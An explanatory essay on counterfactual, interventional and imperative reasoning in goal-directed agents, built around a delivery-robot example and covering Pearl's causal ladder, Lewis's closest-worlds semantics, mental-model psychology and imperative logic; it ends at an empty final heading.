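# Counterfactual and hypothetical reasoning in goal-directed artificial agents

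## What is being asked when we ask whether an agent needs hypothetical reasoning?

Hypothetical reasoning means working out what follows from a supposition that one does not currently take to be true. People do it when they compare two job offers, and years later when they wonder how the other job would have gone. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether a system must do this to pursue goals. It became an engineering question too once people could build machines that use a model to predict the effects of their actions, and others that often perform well without one. Part of the dispute concerns facts about minds and machines, but much of it arises because people mean different things by "reasoning", "need" and "agent", and these differences show up even in a very simple case.

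### A robot at a fork

A robot delivering a parcel comes to a fork. Parked trolleys often block the short corridor, so the robot will deliver on time with probability 0.6 if it goes that way. The probability is 0.8 if it takes the long corridor.

Until this week, a human dispatcher chose the routes while watching the short corridor on a camera. The corridor was clear 60 percent of the time. The dispatcher used it on nine trips out of ten when it was clear and on one trip out of ten when it was blocked. So 54 percent of all trips went down a clear short corridor and 4 percent went down a blocked one, and about 93 percent of the logged trips through the short corridor succeeded. That figure is correct as an observation, but it is a poor guide for a robot that has no camera and must choose for itself, because the robot will find trolleys blocking the corridor 40 percent of the time. The robot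 needs the answer to a forward-looking question, "what if I take the short corridor?", and that answer is 0.6. A robot that used 0.93 instead would prefer the short corridor to the long one and would be late twice as often as necessary.

Now suppose the robot takes the short corridor and gets stuck. The probability that it would have got through if it had taken the long one depends on how the blockages in the two corridors are related. If they are independent, the probability is 0.8. If the long corridor is blocked only on days when the short one is too, perhaps because a broken lift fills both with trolleys, it is 0.5. If the two are never blocked on the same day, it is 1. The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 are the same in all three cases, so no number of trial runs down each corridor would show which answer is right.

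In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2019) sorts causal questions into three levels, known as the rungs of the ladder of causation. Association, as in the dispatcher's log, concerns the probability of y given that one observes x, written P(y | x). Intervention, as in the robot's choice, concerns the probability of y given that someone sets x by acting, written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactuals, as in the case of the stuck robot, concern the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ are what did happen, written P(y_x | x′, y′). Someone who can answer questions on a higher rung can also answer those below it, but not the reverse. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that for almost every causal system, in a technical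 sense of "almost", data from one rung are not enough to answer every question on the rungs above it.

Their medical example shows how much the answers at different rungs can differ. A drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and lowers the survival chances of those who don't. Doctors give it mainly to patients with a certain symptom, which only resistant patients have. Among patients who took the drug, 74 percent survived, compared with 32 percent of those who did not, so the drug appears to help. But if everybody took it, 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody did. About 2 percent of the patients who died untreated would have lived if they had received the drug. No experiment could have produced that last number, because nobody can go back and treat patients who have already died. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate it only because they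 had specified the whole mechanism themselves.

Comparing the corridors beforehand and second-guessing the choice afterwards are both hypothetical reasoning, because both start from a supposition, but only the second-guessing is counterfactual reasoning in the strict sense. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to this distinction and sees no good justification for separating the two upper rungs; *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) takes up his objection. Pearl himself allows that one can rephrase a question about doubling a price as a question about what would happen had the price been double. Still, the three buildings give a reason to keep the distinction, because the stuck robot has to take account of something that has already gone wrong, while the robot at the fork does not.

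### What counts as reasoning

Suppose the robot takes the long corridor, as it should. Very different machinery could lie behind the turn.

One robot might store the statements "if I take the short corridor, I arrive with probability 0.6" and "if I take the long corridor, I arrive with probability 0.8", together with a rule for picking the better option, and derive its action from them. This is formal reasoning, in which explicit rules lead from stated premises to a conclusion. Another robot might use a model of the building to simulate trips down each corridor and compare the results. Simulation needs no "if ... then ..." sentence. A third robot might always turn right at this fork, into the long corridor, because turning right succeeded more often over thousands of training trips. It compares nothing when it turns. But its policy (the rule, however implemented, that maps an agent's situation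 and goal to its action) still carries a little information about outcomes, which an outsider could infer from it. The policy shows that the long corridor is better but not by how much, since a building with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.31 would have produced the same policy.

People who deny that agents need "reasoning" often mean only formal reasoning. Grimaldi (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, argues that the human brain almost certainly does not follow Pearl's formal rules. Drawing on the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, Grimaldi holds that people build a small model of a situation, change one element and look at what follows. The argument relies heavily on an analogy with research in which people depart from the rules of logic and probability, so it is only suggestive. If it is right, few if any humans would count as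 agents under a definition that requires formal reasoning.

*The Role of Language in Intelligence*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994), separates habit from simulation by distinguishing two kinds of creature. "Skinnerian" creatures try actions out in the world and repeat the ones that bring reward, while "Popperian" creatures reject bad actions before trying them. The second name comes from Karl Popper's remark that such a design "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". A Popperian creature needs what Dennett calls an inner environment. This need not be a replica of the world, but it must hold enough information about the world that the actions it favours are mostly ones that would work. A weaverbird may build its nest without an inner environment, relying on fixed, evolved routines that work as long as grass and branches stay as they have been.

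A bird's nest and a child's careful copy of it can look identical, so Dennett suggests changing the circumstances and watching what happens. Beavers stop running water by plugging leaks, and when a researcher named Wilsson played them recordings of running water, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. We can test the robots the same way by widening the short corridor so that it works with probability 0.95, then entering the new figure wherever each robot stores such figures. The formal robot and the simulating robot switch corridors on the next trip. The robot with the habit has nowhere to enter the figure, so it keeps turning right until somebody retrains it. Since the formal and simulating robots both switch, we have to look inside them to tell formal reasoning from simulation. Dennett returned to the scheme in *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018) and stressed that some creatures fall between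 the Skinnerian and the Popperian.

### What counts as needing it

"An agent needs hypothetical reasoning" can be a claim about what the word "agent" means. Moruzzi (2022) makes this kind of claim in *Climbing the Ladder*, arguing that a system must be capable of counterfactual reasoning before anyone can attribute agency to it. On that view, the robot with the habit is not an agent, however many parcels it delivers. A clear case of agency without such reasoning would count against the view, as would a better account of agency that leaves the reasoning out. One also has to check which rung an author has in mind, because one of Moruzzi's examples of counterfactual thinking, a man asking whether he would lose weight if he cycled, is a question about an intervention.

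The claim can instead be about performance: whatever we call the robot, it could not do the job this well without the relevant capacity. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this type in *General agents contain world models*. Roughly, if an agent does nearly as well as possible across a varied enough set of goals with several steps, then its policy can be used to recover a world model, meaning information that predicts the environment's next state from its present state and an action. Such a claim depends heavily on the level of performance required. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action need no such model, so the result does not cover a robot whose only job is to handle one fork.

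Engineers often mean, more literally, that the agent must have a part that predicts outcomes, and that the rest of the agent must use those predictions to choose actions. In principle, one could check this claim by finding the part and disconnecting it. A single capable agent without such a part would refute the claim, even if plenty of information about outcomes were spread throughout its policy.

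Hypothetical reasoning could be necessary for becoming an agent without being any part of what the finished agent does. Perhaps the only practical way to train the robot is to let a simulator compare the corridors ten thousand times, after which the engineers delete the simulator and deploy the robot with only the habit it learned. Dennett gives a reason to expect such cases in nature too: learning by trial and error works well as long as an early error does not kill the learner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry draws a similar contrast about autonomy. Relationships with other people might be causally necessary for becoming autonomous, or they might be constitutive, that is, part of what being autonomous is.

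### What counts as an agent

Definitions of agency range from very generous to very strict. A popular textbook definition in artificial intelligence counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes thermostats. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, under which a system has "functional agency" if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, a self-driving car meets it to some degree, and humans meet it most fully.

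Miehling and colleagues' scale grades the middle condition by Pearl's rungs, so its highest grade of agency includes counterfactuals by definition. The scale can still be used to describe systems, but not as evidence that advanced agency requires counterfactuals. A scale that doesn't assume the answer has to grade systems by what their behaviour responds to and by who sets their ends, meaning the states of affairs they pursue.

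| Grade | What its behaviour responds to | The delivery robot at this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The gap between a reading and a fixed setpoint, as in a thermostat | Brakes when an obstacle comes within half a metre |
| Trial-and-error learner | What has paid off before | Prefers the long corridor after many rewarded trips, and keeps using it for a while after the parcels stop mattering |
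| Goal-directed agent | What an action brings about, and how much that outcome is worth to it now | Turns back as soon as it learns that the customer has cancelled |
| General agent with given ends | The same, across many ends and many steps | Takes an unfamiliar list of errands and finds a workable order and route |
| Agent that selects and revises its own ends | Also its grounds for having the ends it has | Takes up keeping the corridors clear as an end nobody gave it, and later drops it for a better one |

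The bottom of the scale is in dispute. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame. If so, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on the frame. The last row of the table also ranges from choosing a task unprompted to much more demanding capacities. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette, set persons apart. Michael Bratman has pointed to standing policies about which desires to treat as reasons.

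The rows also do not form a single line of progress. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means, which is finding one's own way to a given goal, from autonomy in ends, which is generating the goal. A self-driving car has considerable autonomy in means but gets its destination from a passenger. At the other extreme, the *Agency* entry reports a proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues that bacteria are minimal agents because they regulate their interactions with the environment to keep themselves in existence. On this account, a bacterium has an end of its own without mentally representing it, while the artificial systems of 2009, when the proposal appeared, were not even minimal agents.

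### Two cases where the answer changes

Take the thermostat, and suppose that someone replaces the heater it controls with a device that cools the room. The thermostat goes on switching the device on whenever the room is cold. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, so for them the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is one, since designers who knew about the cooling device would have wired things differently. Does the thermostat need hypothetical reasoning, then? If the question is whether it must have a predicting part inside, plainly not. If the question is what it took for there to be a working thermostat, the answer may well be yes, because somebody probably had to think through what a heater would do to a cold room.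 Kenton and colleagues say much the same of a trained policy that no longer learns: in general the policy is not an agent, and the training process is. (Their definition contains a "would", but that is a fact about the system which an observer can test. The system itself does not have to entertain it.)

The other case is a robot from the fourth row of the table, a single trained network with no separate model of the building, which handles almost any list of errands nearly as well as possible. If the question is whether this performance requires hypothetical reasoning, and implicit information about outcomes is enough to qualify, then the proof by Richens and colleagues supports a yes, provided the building meets its assumptions. The proof does not establish that the robot must simulate its options before it moves. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they show the policy encodes a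 world model and leave open whether the agent uses it to plan.

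## How do conditionals and counterfactuals represent a situation that is not the present one?

A robot might accept the sentence "if I take the short corridor, I arrive" and then take the long one. The sentence is then about a trip that never happens, so nothing the robot observes on its way will directly confirm or refute it. Yet some of these claims are right and others are wrong, and a robot that relied on the wrong ones would be late more often. So there has to be some account of what makes them right, and the simplest candidate comes from elementary logic.

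### Why a truth table is not enough

Logic textbooks translate "if p then q" as the material conditional, which is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. In *Another way to look at counterfactuals*, the linguist Wolfgang Klein gives the example "If Isa is in Berlin, she is in Marseille", which sounds false but is true as a material conditional if Isa is in Salamanca.

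Now suppose the robot is going to take the long corridor. Then "if it takes the short corridor, it arrives" is true, and so is "if it takes the short corridor, it never arrives". The same goes for any option the robot passes over, so material conditionals can't tell it whether the option was worth passing over. (An agent that can prove in advance what it will do faces a worse version of this trouble.)

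No other truth table would do better for counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) shows why with two sentences about the singer Janis Joplin. It is true that she would metabolize food if she were alive today, but false, given her views on consumerism, that she would drive a Mercedes-Benz. Both sentences have a false "if" part and a false "then" part, so any truth table would give them the same truth value.

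The philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed a stricter reading, on which q must hold in every possible world (a complete way things could be) where p holds, within some relevant range of worlds. This handles the Isa example, but it seems to demand too much. "If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race" can be true even if "If I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would have lost" is also true. Defenders of the strict reading reply that mentioning the broken leg widens the range of worlds under discussion. Some evidence for this is that the two sentences sound contradictory in the opposite order.

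Chance is a harder problem for the strict reading, as the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* points out. If a fair coin is never flipped, most people would still say it had a 50 percent chance of landing heads if flipped. On the strict reading, the chance that "if the coin had been flipped, it would have landed heads" is true is zero, because flipping the coin does not guarantee heads. Likewise, neither corridor guarantees that the robot will arrive, so both conditionals are false and the robot again has no ranking of the corridors.

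### The closest worlds

Nelson Goodman identified the underlying difficulty in 1947. Someone who says "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match is dry and that there is oxygen in the room. They can't assume all the actual facts, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman suggested keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match. But the only explanation of "cotenable" he could find was that these facts would still hold if someone struck the match, which is another counterfactual.

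Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, working at about the same time in the late 1960s and early 1970s, compared whole worlds instead of listing facts. In Lewis's version, "if p were so, q would be so" is true if some world where p and q both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where p holds without q. Put more simply, one goes to the nearest worlds where p is true and checks whether q is true there. This explains the athlete: the nearest worlds in which I am an Olympic athlete are ones where my legs are intact, and one has to go further out to find the broken leg. (Lewis also counts the conditional as true if p holds in no accessible world at all. Klein objects that this makes "If 221 were a prime number, it would divide by 17" true.)

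To apply the idea to the robot, we need to know why the corridors get blocked. Suppose a crowd gathers in the building on 40 percent of days and fills the short corridor, which is clear on all other days. The long corridor is always clear when there is a crowd, perhaps because the staff move the trolleys out of it for visitors, and is clear two times in three otherwise. The success rates are still 0.6 for the short corridor and 0.8 for the long one, and the two are never blocked on the same day. Now suppose the robot takes the short corridor and gets stuck. Presumably, in the nearest world where it takes the long one, the crowd is still there, the staff have still moved the trolleys, and the robot arrives. So "if it had taken the long corridor, it would have arrived" is true.

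Most of the criticism is aimed at that "presumably". Lewis first took closeness to be overall similarity in the familiar sense. Kit Fine replied in 1975 with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war". If there never is a nuclear war, a world where Nixon presses the button and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world in ruins. On that account the sentence should be false, but it seems true. The stuck robot raises the same problem on a small scale. A world where it takes the long corridor and a freak fault stops it there is very like the actual one, since the parcel is late and the customer complains in both.

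Lewis answered in 1979 with a ranking of what matters:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of natural law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts.

The short circuit now counts against a world, because it is an extra small miracle that produces only an approximate resemblance to the actual world afterwards. But the ranking has trouble with a case from Sidney Morgenbesser. Someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin comes up heads. It seems right that you would have won if you had bet. That judgement holds the result of the toss fixed, although the toss came after your decision and Lewis's fourth rule gives such a fact little or no weight. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of cases like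 this.

Several critics suspect that the ranking's only justification is that it produces the verdicts it was designed to produce. The linguist Angelika Kratzer's complaint is milder: the similarity theory is not wrong about particular examples, but it "stays vague where our intuitions are relatively sharp". Her objection is the more serious one for anyone building a robot, because the programmer would have to supply the measure of closeness, and the theory doesn't explain how to get one by studying the robot's environment.

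### Changing one equation

Judea Pearl's approach starts from the mechanisms that produce events. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) introduces it with two sentences that philosophers have discussed since the 1970s. Almost everyone accepts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Pearl's explanation is that we treat the "if" part of the first sentence as new evidence and add it to what we already know, including that Kennedy died. For the second, we roll history back and rerun it with Oswald not shooting, which leaves open whether Kennedy dies. The dispatcher's choice of the short corridor differs from the robot's in the same way, because only the dispatcher's choice was evidence that the corridor was clear.

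A structural causal model gives a precise way to rerun a situation with one thing changed. It contains background factors, which the model does not explain, and other variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the rest. The values of the background factors determine those of all the other variables. To suppose that X had the value x, one replaces the equation for X with X = x and solves the model with the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes Y_x(u) for the value that Y then takes when the background factors are u. Unlike accounts based on nearest possible worlds, this method does not require a search for the nearest world, a contrast that *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026) also draws.

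In the robot's building, the background factors are whether there is a crowd and, on days without one, whether the long corridor happens to be clear. The robot's route has its own equation, and because the robot has no camera, the route does not depend on the crowd. Arrival depends on the route and the background factors together, which leaves three kinds of day:

| State of the building | Probability before setting out | Short corridor | Long corridor | Probability once the robot is stuck in the short corridor |
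|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.4 | blocked | clear | 1 |
| No crowd, long corridor clear | 0.4 | clear | clear | 0 |
| No crowd, long corridor blocked | 0.2 | clear | blocked | 0 |

Before setting out, the robot asks an interventional question. It replaces the equation for its route with "long", keeps the probabilities in the second column and adds up the days on which it would arrive:

P(arrive | do(long)) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8

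The same sum for the short corridor gives 0.6.

Once the robot is stuck, answering the counterfactual question takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. In the abduction step, the robot infers the background factors from what happened. Only a crowd blocks the short corridor, so the probability of a crowd rises from 0.4 to 1. In the action step, the robot replaces "short" with "long" in the equation for its route. In the prediction step, it solves the equations again using the updated background. The long corridor is always clear when there is a crowd, so the robot would have arrived with probability 1.

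The probabilities 0.8 and 1 come from the same equations and the same change of route, but 0.8 covers every day on which the robot might set out, while 1 covers only the days when the short corridor fails. The short corridor succeeds on six days in ten. There is no crowd on those days, and the probability that the long corridor would also have worked is 2/3. Averaging 2/3 for those six days with 1 for the other four gives 0.8. A robot that used 1 as its forecast for tomorrow would be overconfident, because there may be no crowd tomorrow. A manager who used 0.8 to judge whether the long corridor would have prevented yesterday's delay would be underconfident, because it certainly would have.

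The robot may also still be facing the crowd, with time to turn back. Its chance in the long corridor is then also 1, provided that the crowd stays and the corridor remains clear. But this is a question about the future, and the robot now has better information than it had at the fork. It has to update its view of the building, but it doesn't have to suppose that it acted differently.

The answer of 1 depends on the mechanism and can't be inferred from the success rates alone. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) shows this with an example about a party. Bob attends 90 percent of the time when Ann attends, and stays away 90 percent of the time when she stays away. Tonight both are absent. If Bob misses the occasional party because he is ill or has a paper to finish, the probability that he would be there if Ann were is 90 percent. If he misses parties she attends only because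 he is sometimes angry with her and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the probability is 100 percent, because he would have come tonight if he were angry.

Even when the mechanism is unknown, it is possible to calculate limits on the answer. Given the two success rates, the answer for the stuck robot must lie between 0.5 and 1, which are the values for the two extreme ways the blockages can be related. Balke and Pearl's method finds such limits for more complicated cases.

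The extra step also requires more computation. According to *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025), abduction is the most demanding of the three steps because it means running the model backwards from effects to hidden causes. The added complexity is limited, however, if the model is fully specified. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) analyses a common method that uses two copies of the network, one for what happened and one for what is being imagined, with shared background factors. The treewidth of the doubled network, a measure of how far its structure is from a tree, is at most one more than twice that of the original. Standard methods can still take much longer on the doubled network, since their running time grows exponentially with treewidth.

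### How far the equations settle the matter

Pearl's method easily handles the cases that troubled Lewis. Making Nixon press the button changes the equation for his finger but not the wiring, so the missiles fly. Your bet does not appear in the equation for the coin, so the coin still lands heads. Pearl treats the two theories as partly compatible, noting that one can describe the three steps as moving probability between possible worlds, provided that worlds with the same history count as equally similar. On this view, the causal model supplies the measure of closeness that Lewis left vague.

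The model itself still needs a source. Some philosophers ask whether one can say what a structural equation means without using counterfactuals. If not, Goodman's circle returns. A forum post, *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, raises a more practical worry. A journalist giving evidence at a trial blurts out that the defendant took part in a street brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he had not. A juror who deletes the brawl but still has to explain the journalist's remark may conclude that there is a conspiracy to frame the defendant and that he is therefore innocent, which is clearly not what the judge wanted.

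Pearl's order of steps avoids this result. The remark serves as evidence in the abduction step, and in the prediction step it can disappear along with the brawl that caused it. Another example in the post is harder to answer. Suppose everyone in a gang took part in the brawl. If belonging to the gang led the defendant to fight, deleting the brawl leaves him a gang member. If the brawl was his initiation, deleting it removes his membership too. The method gives a definite answer in each case, but someone has to know beforehand which caused which.

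Another dispute is over whether counterfactuals can assume that outcomes are settled in advance. In the robot's model, the long corridor succeeds on two in three quiet days, and a hidden fact about each day settles the outcome before the robot moves. That is reasonable if the hidden fact is where the staff left the trolleys. If the outcome were pure chance, no such fact would exist. The statistician Philip Dawid has long objected to Pearl's counterfactuals on grounds of this kind. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) agrees with Dawid in rejecting universal determinism and unrealistic variables, and shows that even simple settings produce probabilistic models that cannot be turned into realistic structural ones. But Beckers also agrees with Pearl that a general theory of counterfactuals is possible, and offers one that covers these models.

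Pearl's original method also handles a narrower range of suppositions than Lewis's closest-worlds theory. As Pearl acknowledges in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Lewis's theory can evaluate suppositions such as "had X been x₁ or x₂", but Pearl's method can't, because there is no single value to write into the equation. An agent that compares its options one at a time will seldom need such suppositions.

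### Two possibilities in the mind

People answer "what if" questions without writing down equations, and Pearl himself says the evidence is mixed on whether they reason as his theory would suggest. The main psychological account of how people understand conditionals is Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne's theory of mental models. In this theory, people understand a conditional by imagining the possibilities it allows.

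Byrne (2026) explains in *Imaginative Thought* that someone who hears the factual conditional "if there was an orange in the fruit bowl, there was a banana" imagines a bowl with both fruits and usually stops there. On reflection, they may add an empty bowl, or a bowl with only a banana. The material conditional is true in these three possibilities, but people don't always think of all three, and what they know about the subject can rule some of them out. When people hear the counterfactual "if there had been an orange, there would have been a banana", they imagine two possibilities from the outset: a bowl with both fruits, which they mark as imagined, and a bowl with neither, which they mark as the facts. Someone who understands the factual conditional treats the orange and banana together as still possible. Espino, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2020), in *Possibilities and the parallel meanings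 of factual and counterfactual conditionals*, paraphrase this as a possibility that "remains so". In the counterfactual case, the combination was once possible but no longer is.

One line of evidence comes from eye movements. In an experiment that Byrne describes, people listened to a story about a flower shop while looking at four pictures: roses and lilies, carnations and poppies, and a crossed-out version of each. When they heard "if there had been roses", their eyes tended to stay on the roses and lilies. As they heard the rest, "there would have been lilies", their eyes tended to move to the crossed-out roses and lilies within a few hundred milliseconds. They then looked back and forth between the two pictures. People who heard "if there are roses then there are lilies" tended to look only at the roses and lilies that were not crossed out.

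The theory also predicts which conclusions people will draw. Take the sentence "If Abi pressed the button, the machine stopped". There are four inferences that people might make from it:

| Inference | What they learn | What they conclude | Valid in elementary logic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Abi pressed the button | The machine stopped | Yes |
| Modus tollens | The machine did not stop | Abi did not press the button | Yes |
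| Affirming the consequent | The machine stopped | Abi pressed the button | No |
| Denying the antecedent | Abi did not press the button | The machine did not stop | No |

With ordinary conditionals about abstract matters, people accept modus ponens most often, then modus tollens, then the two invalid inferences at about the same rate, according to *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025). Byrne reports that people make modus tollens inferences far more often from a counterfactual, such as "If Abi had pressed the button, the machine would have stopped", than from the matching factual conditional. She explains that people given the counterfactual already have in mind the possibility that Abi did not press the button and the machine kept running, so learning that it did not stop fits something they have imagined. With the factual conditional, they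 would first have to think of that possibility.

The finding also extends to denying the antecedent. Byrne and Tasso (1999), in *Deductive reasoning with factual, possible and counterfactual conditionals*, report four experiments in which people drew more inferences from sentences like "If Linda had been in Dublin then Cathy would have been in Galway" than from "If Linda was in Dublin then Cathy was in Galway", when the inference depended on the case where neither woman was in the city named. Modus tollens depends on that case, and so does denying the antecedent, which here means concluding that Cathy was not in Galway because Linda was not in Dublin. That conclusion is invalid, since Cathy might have been in Galway anyway, so keeping the facts in mind does not simply improve people's reasoning.

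People conclude from the counterfactual alone that the machine did not stop. That is a sensible default, but the wording does not guarantee it. Klein imagines a detective who does not yet know whether a door was locked. The detective says that if the door had been properly locked, nobody could have opened it, and then asks Dr Watson to check whether the burglars came that way.

Byrne argues that these results are hard to explain if people work out probabilities by fixed rules or intervene on causal models. This seems too strong for causal models. Balke and Pearl's calculation also represents both the actual and the imagined situation, so someone who reasoned that way would have the facts available too. The experiments give good evidence that people quickly bring both situations to mind, an ability that takes children years to develop fully. They give less evidence about how people construct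 the imagined situation when nobody describes it for them. A listener in the flower-shop experiment heard that the lilies went with the roses, whereas the stuck robot has to work out for itself that the crowd would still have been there. Most research on counterfactual thinking has also used young, Western-educated adults, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes.

### What choosing an action requires

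Lewis, Pearl and the mental-model theorists disagree about a lot, but they all start with a base situation, make a small change to it and apply some rule to work out the consequences.

| Account | Base situation | Change | Rule for consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest worlds | The actual world | The smallest departure that makes the "if" part true | See what holds in the closest worlds |
| Structural causal model | Background factors, updated on what happened | One equation replaced | Solve the equations again |
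| Mental models | The facts as the person understands them | The possibility that the "if" part describes | Use general knowledge to fill in the imagined possibility |

The truth of the material conditional depends only on whether p and q are true in the present situation. It did not help the robot because it cannot represent a change to that situation.

An agent that chooses by comparing its options needs all three elements, but in a modest form. The base is the present situation as far as the agent knows it, the change is to its own action, and the rule has to lead from the action to how likely each outcome is. Pearl's formula for the expected utility of an action x, meaning the average worth of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

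EU(x) = Σ_y P(Y_x = y) U(y)

where U(y) is the worth of outcome y. If arriving on time is worth 1 and arriving late is worth 0, the short corridor scores 0.6 and the long one 0.8. Every probability in the formula looks forward. The robot does not have to reconstruct an earlier trip or know how blockages in the two corridors are related, so the same two numbers would serve it equally well in a building where a stuck robot's counterfactual answer was 0.5. They could even sit in a two-line table, with the crowd appearing nowhere. (Whether answering the backward-looking question would help the robot learn to choose better is a separate matter.)

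The robot still has to make the right kind of change. If it treats its own turn as evidence that the corridor is clear, it will get the same misleading 0.93 as in the dispatcher's log.

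## What do imperatives add to a description of alternatives?

The robot at the fork knows that it has a 0.8 chance of arriving on time by the long corridor and a 0.6 chance by the short one, but these probabilities alone don't determine which corridor it should take. A robot designed to delay parcels could use the same probabilities and would take the short corridor. Even a complete list of conditionals describing what each route would lead to, including the battery charge used and the people passed, would not settle the choice. The preference for arriving on time is represented in the utilities, U(y), which the probabilities do not determine.

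*A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) describes the same gap from the point of view of someone watching an agent. Suppose smoking has two effects, pleasure and lung damage. A causal model treats them alike, although people smoke for only one of them. To find out which, the observer has to ask how the smoker would respond if the effects changed. The smoker would quit if cigarettes no longer gave pleasure, but would carry on if they no longer damaged the lungs.

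### A goal is not one more fact

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an agent's goal does not belong among the facts it reasons from. On her view, adding "my goal is to deliver the parcel" to the robot's list of facts would not supply the missing preference. Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, explains why with Anscombe's example of a market in Hereford that has good Jersey cows. The same fact about the market gives someone who wants a Jersey cow a reason to go there and someone who wants to run the farm into the ground a reason to stay away. "I want a Jersey cow" also states a fact, so people with different ends can use it in different ways too. Anscombe later gave the example of a woman who goes to a psychiatrist because she wants to kill her parents. That desire is one of the facts she reasons from, but the desire to be rid of her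 trouble is what moves her to act.

Anscombe also suggested what the difference might be. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) retells her example of a grocery list, which could be an inventory of what someone has bought or a shopping list of what to buy. If an inventory doesn't match the contents of the bag, the list is wrong, but if a shopping list doesn't match, the contents are wrong. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, since a belief should match the world, whereas the world should be made to match a goal.

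The robot might have the entry "parcel in room 12" both on its map and on its task list. While the parcel is still in the post room, the robot should correct the map, which is wrong, but leave the task list as it is and move the parcel. Since the two entries can be identical, the difference has to lie in how the robot uses them. Likewise, a utility such as U(arrive) = 1 is only a number in memory unless the robot uses it to choose actions.

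### Inferring one command from another

Ordinary language uses imperatives for this second direction of fit. "The parcel is in room 12" and "Put the parcel in room 12" seem to have something in common, and the philosopher R. M. Hare proposed dividing each into two parts. The descriptor is the state of affairs that both sentences concern, and the dictor is the part that asserts or commands it. Hansen explains in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* that Hare thought most inferences run from descriptor to descriptor. If so, one could reason about the content as usual and add the command afterwards.

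Commands seem to take part in valid arguments. Hare imagined an officer travelling from London to Edinburgh who is ordered to "go via Coldstream or Berwick" and later told "don't go via Coldstream". Surely the officer can conclude "go via Berwick". But in the textbook definition, an argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Commands are neither true nor false, so they should not be able to take part in valid arguments. This puzzle is known as Jørgensen's dilemma, after the philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen.

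The usual solution replaces truth with compliance, so that an inference from commands to a command is valid if nobody could comply with all the premises without complying with the conclusion. The officer's inference is valid because the only way to obey both orders is to go via Berwick. Hansen shows that several definitions that look different are equivalent, and that they all go back to what Walter Dubislav called a "trick", in which one describes the world where people obey the command, draws conclusions from the description, and turns those conclusions back into commands.

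Hansen doubts that the trick amounts to inference. If a man is staying at his sister's place in San Francisco, he is staying in San Francisco, but someone can doubt that he is at his sister's without doubting that he is in the city. So an attitude to a sentence doesn't generally carry over to what the sentence implies, and anyone who thinks commands are an exception needs to explain why.

An example from Alf Ross suggests that they are not. Anyone who posts a letter has also posted it or burned it, so by the compliance test, "post the letter" implies "post the letter or burn it". The corresponding inference between statements is harmless, because weakening a true statement leaves it true, but weakening an instruction gives the agent more ways to comply. If the robot derived "deliver the parcel or drop it down the lift shaft" from its order and then looked for the easiest way to comply with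 the derived instruction, it would probably drop the parcel down the shaft.

Vranas (2010) argues in *Imperatives, Logic of* that people's conflicting intuitions about Ross's inference cannot be reconciled. In Vranas's own theory, a valid inference between commands has to preserve support from reasons, which comes in a weak and a strong form, and Ross's inference preserves only the weak one. Hansen goes further and concludes that there is no logic of imperatives. We can reason about what a set of orders requires, since "the orders require the officer to go via Berwick" is true or false like any other statement. If that is right, a robot could make all its inferences with statements, as long as it was also disposed to do what its orders required.

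### Plans and to-do lists

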